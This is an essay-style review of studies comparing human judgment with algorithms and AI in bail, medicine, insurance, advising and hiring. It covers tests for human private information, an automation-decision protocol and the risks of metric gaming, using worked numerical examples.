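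People kept up only in the original setting, where about half the offenders were rearrested and a few simple facts were enough. When reoffending was rarer, they overestimated it, even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the true rate. Reaching 89% accuracy on violent rearrest takes no skill, since predicting that nobody will be rearrested is just as accurate. The rankings are a fairer test, in which random guessing would put about 50% of reoffenders in the riskier half. The extra facts helped the new model rank offenders but hardly helped the participants, which is evidence against the assumption that people get more out of a detailed file than a formula does.

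These participants weren't judges, and they had no facts that the model lacked. The experiment therefore tests how well people combine information, which was also Meehl's question, but not whether judges benefit from information the model lacks. Feedback made a large difference, but judges rarely get any. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' estimates of risk and later tell them what happened. That would correct a habit of overestimating risk, though the researchers expect judges' ranking of defendants to be harder to improve.

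### Who has to prove what

People in any job can claim that their work has value no score captures. A careless examiner can say this as easily as a good one, and an employer who accepts it without evidence will protect both. Grove and Meehl heard a similar claim from clinicians who said that the studies didn't apply to them personally. They imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, in which only one or two of the 100 beat the formula. A clinician who says she is one of those few needs a record of her own predictions to show it, which she could get by having somebody tally her hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases. Without a record, they write, clinical experience is "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence".

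This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but an employer still has to decide what to assume until the evidence arrives. Ignoring unscored value until somebody proves it amounts to estimating it at zero. In the earlier example, where people caught half of the 20 unscored harms, that estimate would have been 300 units too low. The demand for a track record applies to both sides, and Wang and colleagues direct it at developers.

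People chase metrics too, so having humans do the work doesn't by itself protect the goal. The teachers in Campbell's example taught to the test, and an examiner whose bonus depends on closed claims has a reason to settle each one as fast as possible. An organisation that keeps its staff because they care about the real goal should check that their pay doesn't reward them for ignoring it.

### Delay and error have victims

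Keeping a weaker decision-maker harms the people whose cases she gets wrong. Grove and Meehl list the patient, the criminal defendant, the taxpayer and the future victim of a rapist or an armed robber among those who suffer from poor predictions. Slow decisions also do harm. If one person reviews 900 claims at ten minutes each, the work takes 150 hours, and the last claimant waits about four weeks for a decision that software could have made on the first day.

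However, different types of error have different victims. In the invented insurance test, replacing the examiner would have spared the insurer 37 wrongful payments but left ten more claimants without money they were owed. Anyone who appeals to the victims of human error must also count the victims of the system's errors.

The pre-trial release tool that New York City had used since 2003 recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. Its replacement, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's team helped to build, recommended release for about 84% of both groups. The city set the new thresholds using estimates of how many more people it could release without more of them missing court. If those estimates were right, the old tool had been recommending against release for a great many people who posed little risk. Both tools were algorithms, so the comparison shows how much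 a better design can matter, but it doesn't show that software beats judges. However, the judges who received the new recommendations released white defendants at a rate 3 points higher than Black defendants, even though the recommendations were nearly equal for the two groups.

### Repairing the metric

When a score leaves out something important, an organisation can change the score. This is Ludwig and Mullainathan's main reply to critics of algorithms in the courts: "It is easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers." They blame most of the algorithms' failures on poor construction, including leaving out payoffs that the builders could have included.

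Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are. An algorithm that can't see which group a defendant belongs to has to treat every arrest record as equally informative. If it can see the defendant's group, it can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence of guilt for minority residents. People are harder to correct. Researchers have shown for two decades that employers discriminate when they read applications, and Ludwig and Mullainathan see little change.

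Builders can also test for goals they left out, as critics ask them to. The bail algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues learned to predict only whether defendants would miss court. When the team checked other outcomes judges might reasonably care about, including rearrest, violent crime and racial disparities, the algorithm also did better than the judges on those.

Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that such checks are rare. They cite a review of 19 risk tools in American corrections that found moderate accuracy at best, and they describe places where decisions returned to the old pattern within a few years of a tool's introduction. Vendors often solve the wrong problem, for example by predicting which offenders are at high risk when an agency needs to know which of them a programme would help. Agencies can't easily tell when this happens, and no regulator requires a trial before a tool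 is used, whereas the American drug regulator requires trials for medicines. An algorithm may be easier to correct than a person, but its flaws can still persist for years because nobody with access to it has a reason to look for them.

### Systems that receive more context

Defenders of the measured advantage can concede that current scores omit things and still expect the human contribution to shrink. Grove and Meehl argued in 1996 that researchers can encode anything someone has written down, including nurses' notes and a clinician's impression that a patient seems withdrawn. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that courtroom transcripts or video might capture some of what a judge notices about a defendant. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar prediction about firms, where they expect AI to absorb local knowledge. Lin and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since the statistical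 model gained more from a fuller file than people did.

More context helps most with private information, because a fact stops being private once the system receives it. It helps less with an omitted payoff. A conventional algorithm predicts an outcome y from inputs x, so if y is sales, adding the applicant's whole interview to x still yields only a sales prediction, which gives no weight to politeness for its own sake. With a language model, however, an organisation can describe a goal in ordinary words, so it could give a hiring model the transcript and an instruction to consider courtesy. It would still need to test whether the model judges courtesy as well as a manager does, because sales figures don't measure that.

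### If the score omits a goal

Much of the strongest evidence assumes that the measured outcome is the one that matters. Meehl's comparisons, the recidivism experiments, the hiring study and the broken-leg arithmetic all grade predictions against a recorded result. Suppose an examiner overrides 30 of the AI's refusals, and the insurer's rules count 20 of her payments as wrong and 10 as right. By that score, she should stop overriding the AI. But if 15 of the 20 went to seriously ill travellers whom the insurer would have wanted to help despite a missed deadline, she served its goals in 25 of the 30 cases. An outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell her from a careless examiner.

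The case against noise holds up better, because it is hard to name a goal that a judge serves by being harsher after a football defeat. The demand for a track record and the point that people chase metrics also hold up, since neither depends on the score being complete. The argument from victims holds up only in part, because people harmed in ways the score leaves out are also victims.

One proposal is to repair the metric, which works to the extent that somebody can say what is missing and measure it. Some omitted goals are easy to add once someone names them. For example, an organisation can count the applicants who never learn why they were refused. Tacit knowledge of what matters is harder to add, but a person who has it can still grade a sample of decisions, and the organisation can compare her grades for the AI's work with her grades for its staff's.

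## The case for measuring what was left out before removing anyone

It takes time to compare the grades one person gives the AI's work with those she gives the staff's, and the staff have to stay in their jobs meanwhile. People who want to measure first accept that delay. They agree that staff should be scrutinised, but they don't treat the score as final, and they want an organisation to estimate what people in each role add beyond it before removing anyone.

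In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, keeping the staff saves 60 units per batch if they catch half of the 20 unscored harms and wastes 240 if they catch none. Suppose a manager thinks these two possibilities equally likely and can find out which is true by keeping the staff for one more batch. Compared with removing them at once, she loses an average of 90 units on that batch (half of 240 minus half of 60). She then gains an average of 30 on each later batch, because half the time she will have found staff worth 60. The test therefore breaks even after three more batches and isn't worth running if the work is going to change sooner than that. If she could easily rehire the same people, she could instead remove them first and see what goes wrong.

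### Effort and verification

Accuracy tests usually treat people's effort as fixed, but effort can depend on who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give a decision to either an employee or an AI. The AI's choice is closer to what the organisation wants. But the organisation also needs the employee to put effort into finding out what each option is worth, and she has less reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway.

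In a hypothetical example, a firm has to choose a supplier. An AI choosing alone earns the firm €70. With an employee's findings about the suppliers, the AI would earn it €100. The employee earns it €90 when she investigates and decides herself, because she sometimes picks a supplier that is pleasant to deal with over one that is slightly better. But she doesn't investigate when the AI has the final say, so the firm earns €20 more by leaving the choice to her, even though the AI would choose better from the same facts. If the firm then improves the AI until it earns €85 alone, and she starts to accept its suggestions without investigating, the firm earns €5 less than it did before.

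Athey and colleagues find that an organisation that wants this effort is more likely to give the employee authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and to adopt an AI that may be biased. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020) describes the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel". The argument is theoretical, and it is no reason to keep a person in a role where there is nothing to find out, such as copying figures from invoices. A firm could check whether the argument applies by recording how often staff look into a case under each arrangement.

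In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more concerned with a shortage of people who can check AI's work. They divide work by whether anyone can measure it, and expect the cost of measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing power. Verification would then limit how much useful work an economy gets from AI. They sort tasks by how much it costs to automate them and to have a human verify the result.

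| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive or impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Good scores are most misleading in the Runaway Risk Zone, where an AI's output can satisfy every measure and still miss what people wanted. Firms have a reason to use it anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also warn against having one AI verify another, since both may have the same blind spots.

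Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop". People become good at verifying work by first doing the routine version of it, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs saves money now and has fewer experts later. Comparing people and AI in a single role can't reveal this loss, because it appears years afterwards and in a different role. None of this is a measurement, and Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to make more kinds of work measurable and to give people new ways to practise. Still, their framework suggests what to estimate for each role: what it would cost to check the AI's work, and who will be able to check it in ten years.

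### A protocol for deciding role by role

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, turns the idea into a procedure. An evaluator fills in a form about a role, and fixed formulas convert the answers into four risk scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that the role is riskier to automate. The role then goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails.

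| Gate | What it covers | Passes if | Outcome if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Saving as a share of current cost | At least 15% | Preserve |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | How hard the knowledge is to write down or rebuild, and how serious errors are | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience | Manual backup, tolerance for downtime, handling of new threats, dependent systems | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
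| 4. Regulation | Effects on customers, legal duties, cost of bringing human oversight back | Below 0.70 | Hybrid |
| 5. Trust | Customer contact, public visibility, morale, number of staff | Below 0.70 | Augment |
| Final check | Weighted average of the four risk scores | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

"Preserve" keeps the human role. "Augment" means that AI assists and a human decides, "hybrid" means that AI does the work and a human supervises, and "automate" is for roles that pass every check. The final check is for roles with several moderate risks. It takes a weighted average of four scores, with weights of 0.30 each for tacit knowledge and regulation, 0.25 for resilience and 0.15 for trust. A role that scores 0.65 on all four passes every earlier gate, but its weighted average is also 0.65, so it becomes hybrid.

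One of the worked examples is a role that approves loans in the United Kingdom. The regulatory score is

0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × jurisdiction + 0.2 × reversal cost

The role affects customers directly, involves credit decisions and handles sensitive data, so it scores the maximum of 1.00 for consequences. Three bodies audit it, regulation requires a human in the process, and regulators have punished failures before. With a multiplier of 1.1 for the United Kingdom, the jurisdiction score is 0.913. Bringing back human oversight would cost €200,000, which the protocol divides by a ceiling of €500,000 to get 0.40. The total is 0.400 + 0.365 + 0.080, or about 0.85, which is above 0.70, so the role becomes hybrid.

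Much of this result comes from a single answer. If regulation didn't require a human, the jurisdiction part would fall to about 0.51 and the total to 0.68, and the role would pass the gate. Here the protocol mostly leads the bank to what the law already requires. The order of the gates matters too. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues give an adviser in a bank branch a trust score of 0.90, which leads to "augment" and leaves her in charge. If her role also failed the regulation gate, it would become hybrid, with the AI doing the work, because the protocol would stop before reaching the trust score.

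Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply the protocol to four internal roles, each with a saving of 50%, so a rule based only on cost would automate them all. The protocol automates invoice entry. It preserves the triage of production failures, which has a resilience score of 0.82 because it has no manual backup and five automated systems depend on it. It also preserves senior reviews of system architecture, which have a tacit knowledge score of 0.80, and augments the coaching of managers, which has a trust score of 0.83.

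These results show how the formulas behave, but they can't show that the decisions are good. The roles are stylised profiles, and the weights and thresholds come from a consensus among experts inside the lab, who say these values are not official Santander policy. The deciding threshold could rise by at least 14% without changing the outcome for any of the four roles, but this tests only the arithmetic and would be true even if the scores had no connection with real losses. The team has begun to compare the protocol with past automation decisions whose consequences are known, but has no results yet.

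The protocol also includes a warning for losses that build up across roles, triggered when automated steps make up at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless regulation requires a human somewhere in it. For example, five steps in a loan application might each be safe to automate, but automating all five would leave nobody who could take over when something failed.

### Risk as a price or as a limit

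Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, propose a simpler rule. An organisation that wants to minimise its costs should replace a person with AI if and only if

C(AI) + λR(AI) < C(human) + λR(human)

where C is cost, R is risk and λ is how much the organisation cares about risk. The AI's risk combines unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation. The human's includes errors, absence and turnover. In the invented insurance test, a claim costs €1 by AI and €20 by hand. If λ is 1 and the risk is worth €15 a claim for the AI and €5 for the examiner, the totals are €16 and €25, and the AI replaces her. Its risk would have to exceed €24 before she kept the job.

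Banerjee and Singh's rule counts risk as a cost that a large enough saving can always outweigh, while the Santander protocol sets a limit on it. Under the protocol, once a role has passed the first gate, it makes no difference whether the saving is 16% or 95%. This stops a big, certain saving from outweighing a loss that is hard to put in euros. But it also means that a score of 0.69 at a gate has no effect there, while 0.71 blocks full automation, however much people would gain from it. Banerjee and Singh's rule has no such cutoff, but an organisation that can't price the loss of tacit knowledge may leave it out, which brings back the problem the critics started with.

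Banerjee and Singh are fairer to AI in one respect, because they count the risks that people bring. The four Santander scores don't count favouritism or careless work. An evaluator may add better quality to the benefits at the first gate, but that can't offset a role's failure at a later gate.

In Banerjee and Singh's basic model, a task goes entirely to whichever side, human or AI, has the lower cost. Sharing it is best only when the two are tied or when another constraint applies, such as a legal minimum of human involvement. This follows from adding up the two sides' costs separately, which excludes any gain from a person and an AI working together. The result is therefore not evidence against complementarity, and Banerjee and Singh note that interaction effects could make shared work the best choice.

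### When the new score becomes a target

A score for the value that existing metrics leave out is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it once jobs depend on it. The Santander formulas can be used to calculate how easily someone could change the result.

The trust score rises with the number of people in a role, up to 50. The manager coaching role has 50 people. With five coaches doing the same work, its score would fall from 0.83 to about 0.68, the role would pass every check, and the protocol would automate it. A department that wants to protect a role from automation therefore has a reason to hire more people for it. It also has a reason to keep poor records, because lowering a role's documentation rating from best to worst raises its tacit knowledge score by about 0.11. Keeping the knowledge among a few people adds another 0.03.

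One entry appears to be reversed. Answering that a role detects new kinds of threats lowers its resilience score by about 0.17. A loan-approval role that scores 0.61 without this ability would score 0.44 with it, so staff who spot new kinds of fraud would be rated easier to automate than staff who don't.

Managers who want to cut jobs can use the same form. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that an institution could adjust the settings to make a decision it had already made look like the result of a proper procedure. Their main safeguard is a signed and dated record of every change to a weight or threshold. But a manager could shift the trust score without changing either, because each point on the five-point rating of a role's effect on the brand moves the score by about 0.06. Nobody has yet measured whether two evaluators would give the same rating.

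The regulatory score can reflect professions' long-standing efforts to protect themselves. Banerjee and Singh cite the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued that professions defend their territory through licensing and claims to legitimate authority. A rule that requires a human raises the score by the same amount whether it protects customers or the profession that lobbied for it. Staff also have a reason to be wary of the exercise, because experts who record what they know produce the data that trains their replacements, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse."

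An estimate of unscored value is still worth making even if people might game it, because without one an organisation usually counts that value as zero. The organisation can make gaming harder by having two people with no stake in the role rate it separately, and by later comparing their ratings with what happened. It can also rely less on ratings of the role and more on trials of what changes when people take part.

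### Trials instead of ratings

*Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI solve a task together. It argues that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues) makes the same case.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing and L is minutes of human time. Under its method, researchers report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and how much performance improves with each additional minute of human time.

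For the insurer, the last figure would show how much human work to keep. Suppose the AI alone decides 90 of 100 claims correctly, one hour of an examiner's time raises that to 95, and a second hour raises it to 96. If a wrong decision costs €30 and an hour of her time costs €40, the first hour prevents €150 of errors and the second only €30. The insurer should therefore pay for one hour, which it could not have worked out just by testing the examiner against the AI.

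Such studies are still rare. They cost more than automated tests and are harder to reproduce, and many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments with people. The Stanford lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

Even a trial of bail decisions has to deal with the problem of selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to do so in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release a defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a crime, or commit a violent crime. The judge saw the resulting recommendation in a random selection of cases.

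Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, the two sets of cases should contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well if released on a signature. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 100 who don't when she has no recommendation. With one, she releases 620 and 105. She must have demanded cash bail from 20 fewer people who didn't need it, even though nobody knows how many such people were in each group. She also released five more people who caused trouble, so she made 15 fewer errors overall.

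D'Amour points out that a court needs only two familiar figures for this, how many people it releases and how many of those fail. The change in loss is

(1 + ℓ) × change in failures − ℓ × change in releases

With ℓ at 1, that is 2 × 5 − 25, or −15.

In the real trial, seeing the recommendation had some influence on the judge but didn't change her error rate. Her decisions differed from it in 30% of cases when she hadn't seen it and in about 25% when she had.

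Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the formula alone, because it would release some people on a signature whom the judge did not. These people made up 9.4% of the cases she decided unaided. The simplest method, which D'Amour sets out, gives a range twice that wide, or about 19 percentage points, when both errors count equally. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed it by combining both groups. They found that the formula alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

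The Dane County evidence was against replacing the judge and gave the court little reason to use the tool. But the data were interim results from one county, the formula is far simpler than current AI systems, and the language model dates from 2024 or earlier. The trial also can't show why the judge did better, which would take a separate test of whether she knew things that weren't in the formula.

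Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their method that raises the objection about proxies again. They judge each decision only by what the defendant would have done if released on a signature. If a defendant would commit a crime with or without cash bail, their method counts demanding bail as correct, even though bail would not prevent the crime. Distinguishing this defendant from one whom bail would have stopped requires stronger assumptions than a randomised trial can guarantee.

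## Whether people know things the algorithm does not

The judge in Dane County may have made fewer errors than the formula because she had information about the defendants that the formula didn't have. If so, the court would lose that information by removing her from the decision. Or she may have made better use of the same facts, in which case a better formula could match her.

An accuracy comparison can't tell these explanations apart. It can't even show that a less accurate person knows nothing useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with a simple model:

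Y = X + U + noise

Y is the outcome, X is what the record contains, and U is something only the expert can observe. The algorithm receives X and uses it well. The expert observes both X and U but notes only whether each is a good or a bad sign.

Suppose a patient's test results add three days to the average hospital stay or subtract three, and what he tells the doctor adds one day or subtracts one. The algorithm has only the test results, so it is always wrong by one day. The doctor adds a day for each bad sign and subtracts a day for each good one, so she is always wrong by two. When both signs are bad, for example, she predicts two extra days and the patient stays four extra days. But anyone who had both the test results and her prediction could work out the exact stay. If the test results are bad, the patient stays four extra days when she predicts two, and two extra days when she predicts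 none.

A second doctor ignores what patients tell him and uses the test results alone to predict either one day more or one day less than average. He is wrong by one day or by three, which also averages two. The doctors look equally accurate and less accurate than the algorithm, but only the first doctor's predictions could improve the algorithm's.

### Swapping doctors' decisions

To detect this kind of knowledge, Alur and colleagues look for pairs of cases in which the algorithm's inputs are identical. If experts know nothing relevant beyond those inputs, it is a matter of luck which case in a pair got which decision. Swapping the two decisions should then remove errors as often as it adds them. Formally, the hypothesis under test is

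Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that once X is fixed, the expert's decision Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y. The researchers flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, count the errors in the new dataset, and repeat this 1,000 times. If hardly any of the reshuffled datasets has as few errors as the real one, the experts' decisions contain information that X does not.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which rates a patient's risk from nine items such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated admission as the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within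 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

With a cut-off of 7, which maximises accuracy, the score was right 79% of the time and the doctors 55%. Much of that gap reflects a difference in aims. In every 1,000 patients, the doctors would send home about 4 who needed hospital and admit about 440 who didn't, while the score would send home about 113 who needed hospital and admit 93 who didn't. The doctors' decisions are better if sending home one patient who needs hospital is worse than admitting about three who don't. At the cautious cut-offs that guidelines recommend,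 the score and the doctors are much closer.

The researchers then paired up almost the entire sample, making 1,808 pairs, of which 1,543 matched on all nine items. In most pairs a swap changed nothing, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. In the other 70 pairs, 66 swaps raised the number of errors and 4 lowered it. If the doctors had no extra information, about 35 swaps would be expected in each direction, and the probability of a split this uneven would be below 0.001. When the researchers used only 1,000 pairs, each matched on all nine items, the split was 42 to 2.

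The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out. It may have been whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. That information may also be missing from the patient's record.

The amount of information looks small or large depending on the measure. Swapping decisions at random would add about 62 errors on average, lowering accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. But half of those errors, about 31, would be patients sent home who needed hospital care. The doctors missed only about 15 such patients in the whole sample, so random swapping would roughly triple the number.

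The result compares doctors' knowledge with nine items, so it doesn't show that doctors know more than any possible system. Software given the full record might have some of the information they use. Admission can also affect the outcome. If a doctor admits one of two identical patients, that patient is on hand for an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome, while the other goes home and may recover without one. A different specialist decides on the procedure, which limits this problem, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.

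### Images that look alike to every model

Identical pairs are easy to find with nine items but almost impossible with images. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore groups cases that look alike to a whole set of models. Within such a group, each model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome. If a person's predictions are more than weakly related to it, she has picked up something that the models missed.

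They tried this with 500 chest X-rays, eight models from a public competition and three radiologists, who had to say whether part of a lung had collapsed. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Across all 500 images, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But every model predicted a collapse in 148 images, nearly 30%, and the models were right about 106 of these and wrong about 42.

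The first radiologist recognised 18 of the 42 false alarms but missed 17 of the 106 real cases, so she was right about 107 images, one more than the models. The third radiologist also got 107 right, and the second got only 97. The figure of nearly 30% is the size of the group in which human readings added information, not the share of patients whose diagnosis improved.

Within the group, 72% of patients had a collapsed lung. The proportion was 79% among patients the first radiologist said had one and 49% among those she said did not. A hospital could use her judgments to decide which patients need another scan, even though following them every time would barely change the number of correct answers.

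The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so strictly speaking they had no private information. They detected something in the image that the models had not learned to detect, though newer models may. Other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so what looks like knowledge could also be a habit that radiologists share.

Alur and colleagues report a second experiment in which people did have information that the algorithm lacked. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the most accurate set of participants. Even so, people's guesses helped to separate successes from failures among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly.

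### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Someone who overrules an algorithm may be acting on mistaken beliefs about a case as well as useful knowledge of it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the net effect of such decisions by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and they departed from the recommendation 18% of the time. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so officially they and the algorithm had the same goal.

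Some judges release more people than others, which makes their raw results hard to compare. Angelova and colleagues solve this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky. Her effect is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets a ΔM of zero. It is negative only if she is better than the algorithm at telling who is risky.

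M(algorithm) can't be observed directly because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released (the selective labels problem). The researchers estimate it using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole low-risk group. Repeating this for different risk scores gives M(algorithm) at each release rate. The extension is usually short, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Without this extension, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

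An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the journal version.

The comparison with random release is less certain than the other results. An estimated 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, while 15.9% of those the judges released did so. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were slightly safer than average. But the first figure has a standard error of one percentage point, nearly as large as the gap, and the 69% share has a standard error of 14 points. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain, because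 it held when the researchers changed how they extended the line, counted only violent crimes, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

The differences between judges were too consistent to be just luck. A judge whose ΔM was one point higher than a colleague's in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points higher in the second half. The Dane County trial followed one judge, who may have been unusually good, and this may help to explain why its results were unfavorable to its formula. However, the two studies also measured errors differently.

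These bail judges had little chance to learn anything that wasn't on paper. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video, lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. A doctor who examines a patient can learn much more. The 90% figure is therefore poor evidence about people whose job includes gathering information.

### What the better judges did differently

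The better judges differed from the others mainly in how they handled information in the report that the algorithm didn't use. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as earlier arrests.

The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people about whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct. And they reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they handled a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no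 detectable change.

Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported paying more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race, when deciding whether to demand bail. They were also more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment. Years of experience made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

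Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to show reliably who beats the algorithm, so they put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm. The group therefore probably includes some judges who don't beat it. A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would also have difficulty identifying them. It could more easily tell all of its judges which facts have predicted misconduct.

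### Advisers who act on what they learn

The emergency-room test treats a doctor's decision as a prediction. Many people instead use their private information to choose an action that changes what happens next. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examine student advisers at Georgia State University, which gave some first-year students intensive advising supported by software that flagged those at risk of dropping out. A randomised trial had already found that students in the programme at that university had higher grades than the control group after four years and a higher graduation rate after six. The trial couldn't show how much of this was due to the software and how much to the advisers.

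Five advisers logged what they did at each meeting, choosing from a list of 20 actions. Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swap test to these logs, which covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They matched students who looked similar when they enrolled, then checked whether an action still predicted students' grades or whether they returned the next term. Five actions did, and these made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, so the study estimates that two-thirds of what the advisers did was "plausibly" expert.

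An action must pass the test to count as expert, but passing doesn't prove that it is. Three of the five actions, including warning a student about his progress, were linked to worse results. This is probably because advisers took them with students who were already in trouble, but harmful advice would produce the same pattern. One of the two actions linked to better results was recommending a timetable, which advisers did for most students by default. A student who asks for next term's timetable probably intends to come back whatever the adviser says. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on students' records, advisers' actions and results alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

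They therefore read the advisers' notes. One student needed classes close together because a medical condition made long walks difficult. Another had no permanent home. A third had not been attending and had no books. Few university databases contain such facts, and the advisers used this information to decide what to do as well as whom to help. One student wanted to postpone a mathematics course and the adviser agreed, but when another asked for a break from mathematics without giving a good reason, the adviser talked him into taking the course.

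The notes are good evidence that advisers used private information but weaker evidence of how much. The researchers didn't have the software's risk predictions, so they compared what the advisers knew with what the university knew when each student enrolled. An adviser who reacted to a bad second-year grade would appear to have information the algorithm lacked, even if the grade was in the university's records. The trial ran at 11 institutions, and only Georgia State had significant benefits. Advisers in its programme had about 150 students each, and several of the other institutions struggled to keep caseloads that low. Advisers without time to talk to students can't learn much that isn't already in the software's data.

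### Why knowing something may not help

Even a person with useful information can make worse decisions once she also has an AI's advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

benefit = value of what the AI adds − loss from using it badly

The first part measures how much the AI's advice could improve decisions if the person combined it perfectly with what she already knew. This can be close to zero even for an excellent AI, if its advice mostly repeats evidence she already has. When the second part is larger than the first, the advice makes her decisions worse.

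Amin and colleagues focus on one way of misusing advice, which they call correlation neglect. A person treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own although both are based on the same evidence, so she counts that evidence twice.

Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a doctor will treat anyone whose chance of having it is above 50%. A patient's blood test comes back positive, which multiplies the odds by 6, from 1:9 to 6:9, or 40%. The patient then mentions taking a medicine that often causes false positives, which divides the odds by 3. The correct figure is now 2:9, or 18%. The AI doesn't know about the medicine and reports 40%. If the doctor takes the AI's report as new evidence, she counts the blood test twice, multiplying her odds by 6 again to get 12:9, or 57%. She weighed her private information correctly, but she now treats a patient whom neither she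 nor the AI would have treated alone.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the best arrangement depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

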